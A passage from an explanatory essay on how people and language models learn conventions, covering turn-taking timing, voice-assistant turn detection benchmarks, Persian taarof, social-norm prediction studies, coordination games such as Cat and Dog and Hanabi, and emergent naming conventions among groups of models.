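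To learn a local custom, an agent would have to train on recordings from a place that follows it. The 30 minutes in both studies came from Waymo's recordings of traffic in several American cities, so an agent can't learn from them that the driver on the right goes first on a residential street in Tartu. For some customs, the agent would also need to observe more. The Gigaflow and Tartu agents observed the position, size and speed of other cars but not their lights, so they couldn't have learned what a flash of the headlights means from any amount of human driving.

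## Taking turns in conversation and observing etiquette

When someone in a group stops talking, the others face a version of the telephone problem. If two start at once, both are hard to follow, and if everyone waits, the conversation stalls. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) estimates that each of us takes about 1,200 turns a day. Most go smoothly, although nobody has agreed on an order beforehand.

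### Who speaks next

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, worked out a set of rules from recordings of natural conversation. In their account, people build turns from units such as sentences, phrases or single words. A speaker is entitled to one unit, and its end is a point where the turn can pass to someone else. At that point, these rules apply in order:

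1. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question, that person must speak and nobody else may.
2. If the speaker hasn't chosen anyone, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on.
4. If the speaker does go on, the first three rules apply again at the end of the next unit, and so on until someone else takes over.

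The order of the rules prevents clashes. Suppose Alice asks Bob a question and Carol also has something to say. If the first two rules had equal force, Bob and Carol would both be entitled to speak, but the first rule takes priority, so Carol has to wait. When Alice addresses nobody in particular, whoever starts first gets the turn, and if two people start together, one normally stops.

A good planner could work out much of this from knowing that people find it hard to follow two speakers at once. But other systems would also prevent clashes. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert's account of a society in which people speak in order of rank, so an uncle speaks before an older nephew. The second speaker begins by saying that he agrees and that the previous speaker is older and knows best, but he may then argue for the opposite. Debates and ceremonies also fix the order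 in advance. Levinson and Torreira describe such systems as mostly culture-specific, whereas the rules for ordinary conversation seem to apply almost everywhere.

### How long to wait

The rules don't specify how quickly the next speaker should begin. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared ten languages, including Danish, Japanese and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They filmed everyday conversations, picked out the yes-or-no questions, and measured the time from the end of each question to the start of the response. The time was negative if the response began before the question ended.

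Speakers of the ten languages took a mean of 208 milliseconds to answer a question, according to Horton and Singleton (2022), in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, with a mean of 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, with 469. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* notes that in Dutch the timing of answers didn't differ significantly from that of other changes of speaker, which suggests that answers aren't a special case.

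Other samples give different figures. *Expanded transition spaces* cites a mean of 750 milliseconds for 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, though the methods weren't the same. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds.

In all ten of the original languages, people avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. A planner would expect this, since overlaps make people hard to understand and silences waste time. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that the most common gap in sign languages is also about 200 milliseconds, so the explanation can't just be that voices drown each other out.

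Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund doubted that people aim for no gap and no overlap. In their recordings, 40% of speaker changes involved an overlap, and fewer than 1% had a gap of practically zero. Levinson and Torreira replied that people don't notice gaps or overlaps shorter than about 120 milliseconds, and that overlaps take up less than 5% of the time people spend talking. Both sets of figures could be right, since many short overlaps can add up to little time.

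The usual delay before an answer is a local convention. Nothing about the task favours the 7 milliseconds typical in Japanese over the 469 typical in Danish, but people attach meaning to departures from what they are used to. Levinson and Torreira describe a telephone caller who asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds, and then answered their own question with "Probably not." They report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome replies, such as refusals. Horton and Singleton explain that people judge a delay against the usual rhythm of their own language. A Danish speaker's ordinary "yes" arrives almost half a second later than a Japanese listener would expect, so it could sound reluctant.

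A language's average delay between turns should be easy to learn from recordings. If the delays have a standard deviation of half a second, the average of 100 of them will typically be within about 50 milliseconds of the true mean, which is close enough to distinguish Danish from Japanese. A planner without any recordings would have no way to tell which delay its partner used.

### What voice systems learn from recordings

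The simplest way for a program to decide when to speak is to wait for silence, but a longer silence doesn't necessarily mean that someone has finished. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors for *TurnBench*. The typical pause within one person's turn lasted 0.51 seconds, while the typical silence between speakers lasted only 0.38 seconds. The rules of Sacks and colleagues predict this difference, because a speaker who pauses at the end of a unit resumes only after the other person has passed up the chance to talk.

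Jiang and colleagues used the recordings to test 14 systems. Three people labelled every stretch of speech, and the researchers checked how often each system noticed the end of a turn and how often it mistook a pause for one. These are the results for six of them:

| System | What it relies on | Ends of turns noticed | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple silence detector | Loudness | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 |
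| OpenAI Server VAD | Length of silence | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | Silence and wording | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 |
| VAP | Prediction of who will speak next | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Its own judgement in conversation | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 |
| Moshi | Its own judgement in conversation | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 |

A negative delay means that the system typically reacted before the turn had ended. Human listeners do this too. In the same recordings, leaving out interruptions, they began speaking a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person finished. None of the systems that kept false alarms low came close to this. (The figure differs from the 208 milliseconds for questions partly because these conversations included styles that encourage overlap.)

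People can start speaking so soon after someone else finishes because they predict how the turn will end. Levinson and Torreira note that preparing even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so the next speaker must usually begin planning while the other is still talking. A computer may not need 600 milliseconds to choose a word, but it still has to judge from grammar, meaning and intonation when a turn is nearly over. A planner could work out that prediction would help, but it would have to learn the language and its intonation from people.

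Gemini and Moshi are full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. For each recorded conversation, Jiang and colleagues played one speaker's half to the model, which stood in for the other speaker. Like the replayed drivers in the driving tests, the recorded person couldn't react to the model. Gemini's delay also included the time needed to produce an answer and send it over the network. A 1.2-second silence from a person might suggest reluctance, but users may learn not to interpret a machine's delays that way.

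Interruptions are harder to recognize because listeners often say "mm-hm" to show that they are following, without wanting the turn, and at first this sounds the same as an interruption. OpenAI's Server VAD reacted within about 0.2 seconds and caught 99% of interruptions, but it also reacted to 46% of the sounds that weren't interruptions. VAP waited about a second, caught 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to 10.7% of the other sounds.

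How likely a listener's sound is to be an interruption also depends on the kind of conversation. In casual talk, people made 5.2 supportive sounds and 2.05 interruptions per minute, so 28% were interruptions. In arguments, 45% were. An assistant that stops talking whenever the listener makes a sound will therefore be wrong more often in casual talk than in arguments.

Models also had difficulty with turn-taking in earlier tests. Jiang and colleagues report that in *Talking Turns*, a 2025 evaluation using telephone conversations, models were close to chance on supportive sounds and none reliably detected the ends of turns. Another 2025 test, Full-Duplex-Bench, covers pauses, supportive sounds, smooth changes of speaker and interruptions. Its first version has 727 clips, only 55 of them for supportive sounds, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026).

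Recent scores on this benchmark vary widely. *D2* (2026) lists a system called BayLing-Duplex that always took its turn after an interruption but needed 5.2 seconds to respond. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports an average response time of 0.625 seconds for its own system. In another test, letting that system act as soon as it recognised an interruption, rather than waiting until it had heard enough to reply, raised successful responses from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 1.3.

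Developers mostly supply the missing knowledge by training models on recorded human conversation. Jiang and colleagues released another 104 hours of labelled conversation for training and used it to fine-tune those predictors whose training code was available. Older collections of telephone calls include Switchboard, with about 260 hours, and Fisher, with 1,960. Models don't have to relearn all of this for each language. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts Full-Duplex-Bench to French, predicts that handling pauses depends only weakly on the language, while handling interruptions depends on it most because the model has to understand what the person now wants.

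### An offer that isn't meant literally

Turn-taking has an obvious practical purpose, but a planner often has less basis for inferring etiquette. For example, in taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, people make offers they don't expect others to accept, refuse things they want, and play down compliments.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who took this literally would thank the driver warmly and leave without paying, which would be polite by the standards of many countries. An Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying.

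A planner might suspect that a taxi driver's offer of a free ride is insincere, because a driver who offered every passenger a free ride and meant it would earn nothing. But this inference depends on knowing how often drivers make the offer. After a single ride, the planner couldn't rule out that this driver was generous. Insisting on paying would be a sensible precaution, since a driver who meant the offer could repeat it.

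Gohari Sadr and colleagues turned such exchanges into a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios. They drew the customs from 15 academic and cultural sources, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the scenarios. The right response involves taarof in 70% of the scenarios, while in the rest it would be out of place. Each scenario gives the setting, the two people's roles and what one of them says, and the model has to reply in its own words. GPT-4 judged whether the reply met the written expectation. Its judgements matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

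The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. Heritage speakers are typically people who grew up with Persian at home in another country.

| Group | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

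The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Even these had learned more about taarof than they applied in English, although the English scenarios said that the scene was in Iran. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points.

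Some correct answers also rested on the wrong reasons. GPT-4o scored 43.6% when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man. It sometimes insisted on paying on the grounds that men should pay for women, although the custom in that scenario applied to both sexes.

Further training helped considerably. The researchers tried three methods on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and tested it on 105 scenarios they had kept aside:

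| Method | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | Not given |
| Fine-tuning on labelled replies | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 79.5% | 70.4% |

With only 532 training items, the last method brought the model close to native speakers when taarof was expected. But the test scenarios drew on the same 30 customs as the training items, so the model may have learned those customs without getting any better at others.

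### Whether general principles predict the ritual

A functionalist would reply that politeness isn't really arbitrary. The best-known version of this argument comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who later co-wrote the paper on turn-taking with Torreira. In *Politeness* (1987), they argued that people everywhere want others to approve of them and don't want others to impose on them. Requests, refusals and criticism threaten one or both of these wants, so people soften them. How much they soften an act depends on its weight, W:

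W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture considers the act to be.

The theory correctly predicts some of taarof. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a boss offers an employee coffee, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee offers a chief executive a traditional tea, and the executive should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful. This difference fits the theory, because accepting a favour imposes more on a superior than on a subordinate. The models did best on gifts, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include refusing a gift at first. A custom that recurs in several cultures may well have a general cause, though the researchers suggest the models did well because their training data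 included more about it.

But friends should also insist on paying for each other, even though there is little social distance or difference in power between them. The theory can explain this only through R, which varies by culture, so an agent would need to know something about Iran before it could use the formula.

General politeness was also a poor guide in the benchmark. A program that detects politeness rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. The non-Iranian participants presumably wanted approval and disliked imposing as much as anyone, yet they missed more than half of the cases that called for taarof. They may have been able to work out more than their answers showed, since they didn't know the purpose of the study, and some avoided the Iranian response because it would have felt rude or insincere to them.

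A fairer test would give people or models the principle and ask them to derive the custom. *NormAd* (2024), a benchmark of etiquette in 75 countries, is structured to allow this. It takes customs from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work, and provides a situation for each, along with a specific rule and the broader value behind it. A model given only the information that a country values modesty, for example, would have to infer whether to accept a compliment.

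The number of ritual refusals is probably the hardest part to derive. Suppose guests who want coffee refuse k times before accepting, while those who don't want it always refuse. The host has to offer k + 1 times. Any small value of k works if both people know it. The principles may explain why a guest would refuse at first, and the time each round takes is a reason to keep k low, but neither determines whether k should be zero, one or two.

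A planner that doesn't know k can still make a sensible choice. Suppose 60% of guests want coffee, and the host thinks it equally likely that people here refuse once out of politeness or that they mean what they say. The guest says no. The probability that the guest wants coffee is then

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.43

The host should offer again if an unwanted second offer does less than three-quarters as much harm as leaving a thirsty guest without coffee. This is probably true in most places, so asking twice is a good policy for a newcomer. The sources behind the benchmark also mention that the host can avoid the problem by setting the ritual aside at the start and inviting a genuine answer.

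How much harm a repeated offer does also depends on local custom. In another scenario, a guest who is full has already declined chocolate a couple of times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest is expected to accept out of respect, even without intending to eat it. One non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" But one of the benchmark's sources advises guests who are full to refuse firmly. Even someone who knew the usual number of refusals would therefore still have to judge whether this host was being polite or wanted the guest to take a piece.

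## What language models do with the conventions they have read about

A language model that can state a convention must also judge whether its partner follows it and then act on that judgement, which are separate abilities. Similarly, a passenger who knows about taarof must decide whether an Iranian taxi driver who offers a free ride means it or is being polite, and then accept with thanks or insist on paying. In the taarof tests, some models did much better in Persian than in English, so they apparently did not always act on what they could state.

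Even understanding a request can depend on conventions. *Where Norms and References Collide* introduces a test of this and notes that a robot may need to know the norms of an everyday task, such as tidying, to work out which object someone means.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models are very good at stating what Americans find acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and swearing, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four language models then estimated the average rating for every scenario.

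| Model | Average error (points) | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

People could only answer in whole numbers. Rounding the models' answers the same way lowered the shares in the last column slightly, to between 96.0% and 99.6%.

The comparison gives the models an advantage, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. If half of all Americans would rate a scenario 4 and the other half 8, the average is 6, so everyone's rating is two points off, even for people who know exactly how opinion divides. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness largely reflects what others accept. A follow-up removed the advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the norms too. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating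 society's everyday norms* (2026) reports that the models still did better.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models' answers wouldn't cancel all the mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because it is common in films and novels. They all rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people gave it 4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people saw mumbling as the least disturbing way to talk during a film. If so, the models could have corrected this mistake by reasoning, without knowing anything more about Americans.

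Many of the norms in the test have a practical reason behind them, so an agent that knew what disturbs people could guess that shouting in a lift is worse than reading in a park. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the models know the arbitrary ones.

### The same behaviour in ninety societies

Norms that differ between societies are a better test, since they clearly could have been different. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

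The models' estimates varied too little between societies, with a spread that averaged between 43% and 49% of the real spread. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues think this may be because people write more about how cultures differ over vulgar behaviour.

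Prompting the models in the local language helped a little, but none reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to the answers they gave for the United States and other English-speaking countries.

The survey's participants were mostly students and didn't represent their countries, but targeting the prompt at students barely changed GPT-5's accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out. Either way, a model that predicts Americans better than most Americans do may know much less about how a partner from elsewhere differs from them.

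### One light, two "natural" meanings

Hayler and colleagues' games test the other two abilities, judging a partner and acting on that judgement. In Cat and Dog, Alice can remove the wall for a safe 5 points or signal to Bob with the light. Signalling is better only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the signal correctly.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they might be playing with a different model and should try to score well with it. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it still decided that light on usually means "cat" and signalled. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. It didn't consider taking the half point. Across the models in this game, pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

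Some failures had nothing to do with conventions. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time, which is the best move when playing with a stranger.

Hayler and colleagues then changed the wording but not the payoffs. When the choice was between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and did so even more when the researchers translated the game into German.

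Hayler and colleagues take this as evidence that wording influences the models arbitrarily. They are probably right about the translation, since a German partner has no obvious reason to be less predictable. They are less clearly right about the colours. "On" might suggest one animal to most partners while "red" suggests neither, and an agent that thought so would be right to become more cautious. But different models moved in opposite directions, which counts against this explanation.

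In a third variation, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy. This should help a model that always interprets the light the same way. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on regardless of the animal. It acted as if it had a fixed code that its copy would share, but it had none. Gemini 3 Pro did have one, at least in the ordinary game, where it consistently turned the light on to mean "cat" and so could coordinate with a copy of itself.

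The researchers also had five leading models write programs to play both roles. When both halves of one program played together, they averaged 9.75. Two programs written separately by the same model averaged 2.41, and programs by different models averaged −0.51. The programs often relied on an ordering, but the ordering varied. Some paired "cat" with "on" as the first item in each list, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off".

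### Nine small games

Cat and Dog is one of nine games in the main tests of models choosing their own moves. The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed badly in ordinary play and with a short written rule added about avoiding arbitrary codes. A failure means scoring at or below a low threshold, which is zero in Cat and Dog.

| What the players have to settle | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with the rule | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with the rule |
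|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog: what the light means | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Repeated signalling: what a signal means, over ten rounds | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| The same, but the sender can't see which signal a button shows | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi, with one best code | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, with two equally good codes | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge: who crosses first | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
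| Narrow Tunnel: who gives way | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game: which row and column to choose | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Five identical levers, over ten rounds | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games, so small differences could be due to chance. But these games are simple and the partners were copies of each other, so failure rates of 10% or 20% are high.

The models could build a new convention through practice with a partner much more reliably than they could guess one at first meeting. In repeated signalling, the safe choice earns 50 points over ten rounds and a perfect code earns 100. Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Scrambling the buttons made any code based on labels useless, but Grok still averaged 82.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0.

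### Where shared meanings helped

The models sometimes did better than agents trained by self-play because they knew what words and symbols usually mean. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes, programs by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched the first letter with card 1 and the next with card 2. A planner that ignores labels has to play safe and score 8.

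The models were also good at the game Hint-Guess. One player, the hinter, knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds a red 2 and a blue 3, and knows that the hinter holds a red 2 and a green 1. Showing the red 2 would most naturally mean that the target is the guesser's red 2. If the hinter shows the green 1, the guesser can infer that the target is the blue 3, because the hinter would have shown the red 2 if the target were the red 2.

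Two players could agree that a matching card means "not this one" and do just as well as if it meant "this one". But people expect similar things to go together, and so did the models, which matched the human scores in an earlier study and used the same strategies. The programs that models wrote for this game did badly because they sorted the cards alphabetically or used their position. So the models could act on a shared meaning when choosing a move, but didn't put it into their programs.

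Labels can also cause partners to miscoordinate. In the original Tiny Hanabi, alphabetical order conflicts with the only code that always earns 10 points. Programs averaged 9.48 when the same program played both roles but 6.48 when paired with programs written by other models, because some chose their code by the payoffs and others by alphabetical order.

Another game offered one lever with a payoff of 1.01 and another, marked with a big red arrow, with a slightly lower payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six programs it wrote, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice is reasonable if the partner makes it too, so a model needs some idea of whether its partner will go by the arrow or the payoff. Schelling's respondents had the same problem when several numbers on a list stood out for different reasons.

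### Newer models and longer reasoning

It would be natural to expect stronger models to grow out of these mistakes. Hayler and colleagues checked three newer ones by asking each to play Alice 100 times in each fixed position, at three levels of reasoning effort. This is how often they removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
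| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

They used the light in the remaining cases. More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so about three-quarters of the time.

Smaller models scored worse when they reasoned more. GPT-5 mini's average score in the game fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made these models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that their partner would adopt it. This resembles Lewis's regress, in which further reasoning about a partner's expectations helps only if at least one of the expectations has a sound basis.

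### A rule against arbitrary codes

Under the written rule in the table of nine games, a model should check whether its plan relies on a code that it could swap for an equivalent one, or on roles that the players could exchange, and if so, choose another plan. With this rule, both models removed the wall in every Cat and Dog game. The rule also raised the average from −0.51 to 4.46 in programs by different models.

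The rule gives the models no information about people or their partner. They could evidently identify the code as arbitrary and work out a safe alternative, but often did neither until prompted to check. Hayler and colleagues imagine developers agreeing on such a rule in advance. But in Cat and Dog, Alice could adopt it on her own, because any sensible Bob will name an animal he can see.

The rule had drawbacks. In repeated signalling, both models took the safe choice in every round and scored exactly 50, so Grok's score fell by nearly half. On the Brittle Bridge, which collapses if both players stay on it too long, Grok's copies stopped falling but often wasted the game waiting for each other.

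Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 invent rules and keep the one that worked best with programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast. That rule was shorter than the handwritten one and began, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better than the handwritten rule when Grok played directly. Neither rule improved the models' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

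Both rules work better with strangers than in an established community. The handwritten one rules out arbitrary codes even when the partner uses them. An agent that followed it strictly while playing Hanabi with an H-Group member would not rely on the agreed slot for a finesse, even if it knew the system and had good reason to think its partner did too.

### Seventeen models at Hanabi

In full Hanabi, a more encouraging picture emerged. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five copies. Each model played ten games at each team size. The researchers used three sorts of prompt:

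- **Minimal:** the visible cards, the state of the game and what hints had literally told each player.
- **Full:** a list of the possibilities for every hidden card, some general strategy, and instructions to calculate probabilities.
- **Own notes:** less information, with the model keeping its own record of what everyone knew from turn to turn.

The best models averaged roughly 15 points out of 25, and up to 18 with the full prompt. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. With the minimal prompt, models that reason at length before answering scored above 13, while the others scored below 10.

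Much of the models' weakness was in bookkeeping. The four best models scored an average of 2.7 points lower when they had to keep their own notes than when they were given the full prompt. The scoring was also lenient, because teams that ran out of lives kept their points.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records of other models playing. Imitating their moves raised its score by about 21%, and it began to hint 1s early and play them reliably, which it had rarely done before. Training it on a language model's ratings of possible moves raised its original score with the full prompt by 7.5 points, or 156%. None of this training used human games, so at least in Hanabi, a model can get much better at acting on hints without new evidence about people. However, the models that supplied the examples and ratings had learned from human writing.

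### Whether capability helps

Two claims about capability and coordination conflict less than they seem to. Ramesh and colleagues report that scores between different models rise smoothly with capability, while Hayler and colleagues report that greater capability doesn't reliably improve coordination between strangers.

Ramesh's claim rests on one pair of models. The researchers put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, using the prompt that required players to keep their own notes. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, about 1.7 points above o4-mini alone. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The larger teams also reduced the effect of any clash between the two models, since six of the ten possible pairs in a five-player team consisted of two o4-minis.

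The mixed teams didn't do worse than either model alone, which suggests that the models' habits were broadly compatible. If the models had relied on incompatible private codes, as self-play agents do, the mixed teams should have done worse. But the models might also have had few conventions to disagree about. Off-belief agents at level 1 rely only on literal information, and their scores barely drop when they play with separately trained copies. A score of 15 is low enough to be consistent with that explanation.

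The tasks also reward different skills. In Hanabi, a player earns many points by remembering hints, avoiding needless risks and assuming that a hint has a purpose. Stronger models are better at all of this, whoever their partner is. In Cat and Dog, success depends almost entirely on noticing that no shared code exists, and a model that misses this can't make up for it by playing well elsewhere. Hayler and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Smaller models did worse than larger ones in their small version of Hanabi, but two small models were among the best at Cat and Dog.

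Differences in scoring widened the gap. A misread hint could cost Ramesh's teams a life, but they kept the points they had already earned. In Hayler's small Hanabi, the first misplayed card ended the game with a score of zero, and most failures came from one player assuming a convention that the other wasn't following. Capability therefore seems to help with the parts of coordination that planning can supply. It remains unclear whether it also helps a model judge which conventions a stranger follows, and a single pair of 2025 models can't settle the question.

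### Names that models chose for themselves

Groups of models can also create conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In each group, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five meetings, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group. Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter, most within 15 rounds.

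The copies mostly repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. In one set of trials with two letters, they did the first 99.4% of the time and the second 97.3% of the time. This habit worked because partners kept changing. If two such agents only ever met each other, they would usually both switch after a mismatch and so mismatch again. To match, exactly one of them has to switch, which would happen only about 5% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

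Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a well-known experiment and reproduced its expected outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognising the game wouldn't determine which letter a model chose. Every model they tested also answered, when asked, that it was playing with one partner. The models may well have learned "repeat what worked" from human writing, as Barrie and Törnberg suspect, but that wouldn't explain their choice of letter.

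The groups favoured some letters over others. When the whole alphabet was available, they settled on A, which individual copies already preferred. With ten letters that didn't include A, groups of Claude and Llama 2 still had favourites, although single copies had shown no significant preference on their first move. The bias arose because the copies' responses to their shared history depended on which letters were in it. After one sequence of two failures, copies of one model chose M 85% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that sequence, they chose Q only 45% of the time.

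There is little reason to think these choices match human ones. Flint Ashery and colleagues didn't treat the models as stand-ins for people or give people the same lists of letters. The favoured letters also differed from model to model, so they can't all be what people would choose. People might well settle on A too, for the same reason that many of Schelling's respondents wrote 1. But nobody has shown that when a group of models settles on M or Q, its choice is better than chance at predicting what a group of people would choose.

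The models could learn a name from others, however. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used a different one, and if there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. A model that joined people who all used one name would probably pick it up similarly. But it might not keep the name, because groups of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned an established letter for one the model favoured, even when no agent in the group was committed to the change.

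## How much evidence settles a convention, and about whom

An agent that can't deduce a convention may still need very little evidence to identify it. Suppose it has worked out that only eight conventions would solve a problem, and that they are equally likely. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question about what people do leaves four candidates, a second answer leaves two, and a third leaves one. In general, identifying one of 2ᵏ equally likely conventions takes k such answers, or k bits of information. Better planning can't reduce that number, because planning has already removed every candidate it can.

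How many conventions planning can rule out depends on the problem. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) includes one game where planning rules out nearly all of them and another where it rules out very few. In the first, cars on a grid could follow an enormous number of strategies, but training produced only two conventions, keeping left and keeping right, and choosing between them takes one bit. In the second, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ways to assign symbols to landmarks. A planner can rule out only those that use the same symbol for more than one landmark, which leaves 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840. Choosing among those takes almost 13 bits, less than a quarter of a bit fewer than choosing among all 8,000.

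A convention that is impossible to deduce can still be very easy to learn. Anyone who hears the speaker name each landmark once knows the whole code. Each observation identifies one symbol out of about 20, so it provides more than four bits of information.

The count is only a minimum, because observations can be ambiguous and an agent usually can't choose what it sees. The clone of human Hanabi players, for example, probably saw too few indirect hints to learn them. But some conventions come as a set. If a player is known to use either H-Group or Referential Sieve, one discard on the first turn can show both which card the player will discard next time and what a colour hint means.

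### A survey and a sighting

In the Cat and Dog game, Alice should signal with the light instead of removing the wall for a safe 5 points only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the signal correctly. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people take a lit bulb to mean "cat". Signalling would then score 2 points on average (20 × 0.6 − 10), so she should remove the wall. A larger survey of the same population could make her surer of the 60% figure, but she still wouldn't know whether Bob is in that 60%.

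Now suppose Alice once saw Bob take a lit bulb to mean "cat", and that a sighting like this is misleading one time in ten. The probability that Bob uses this code is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

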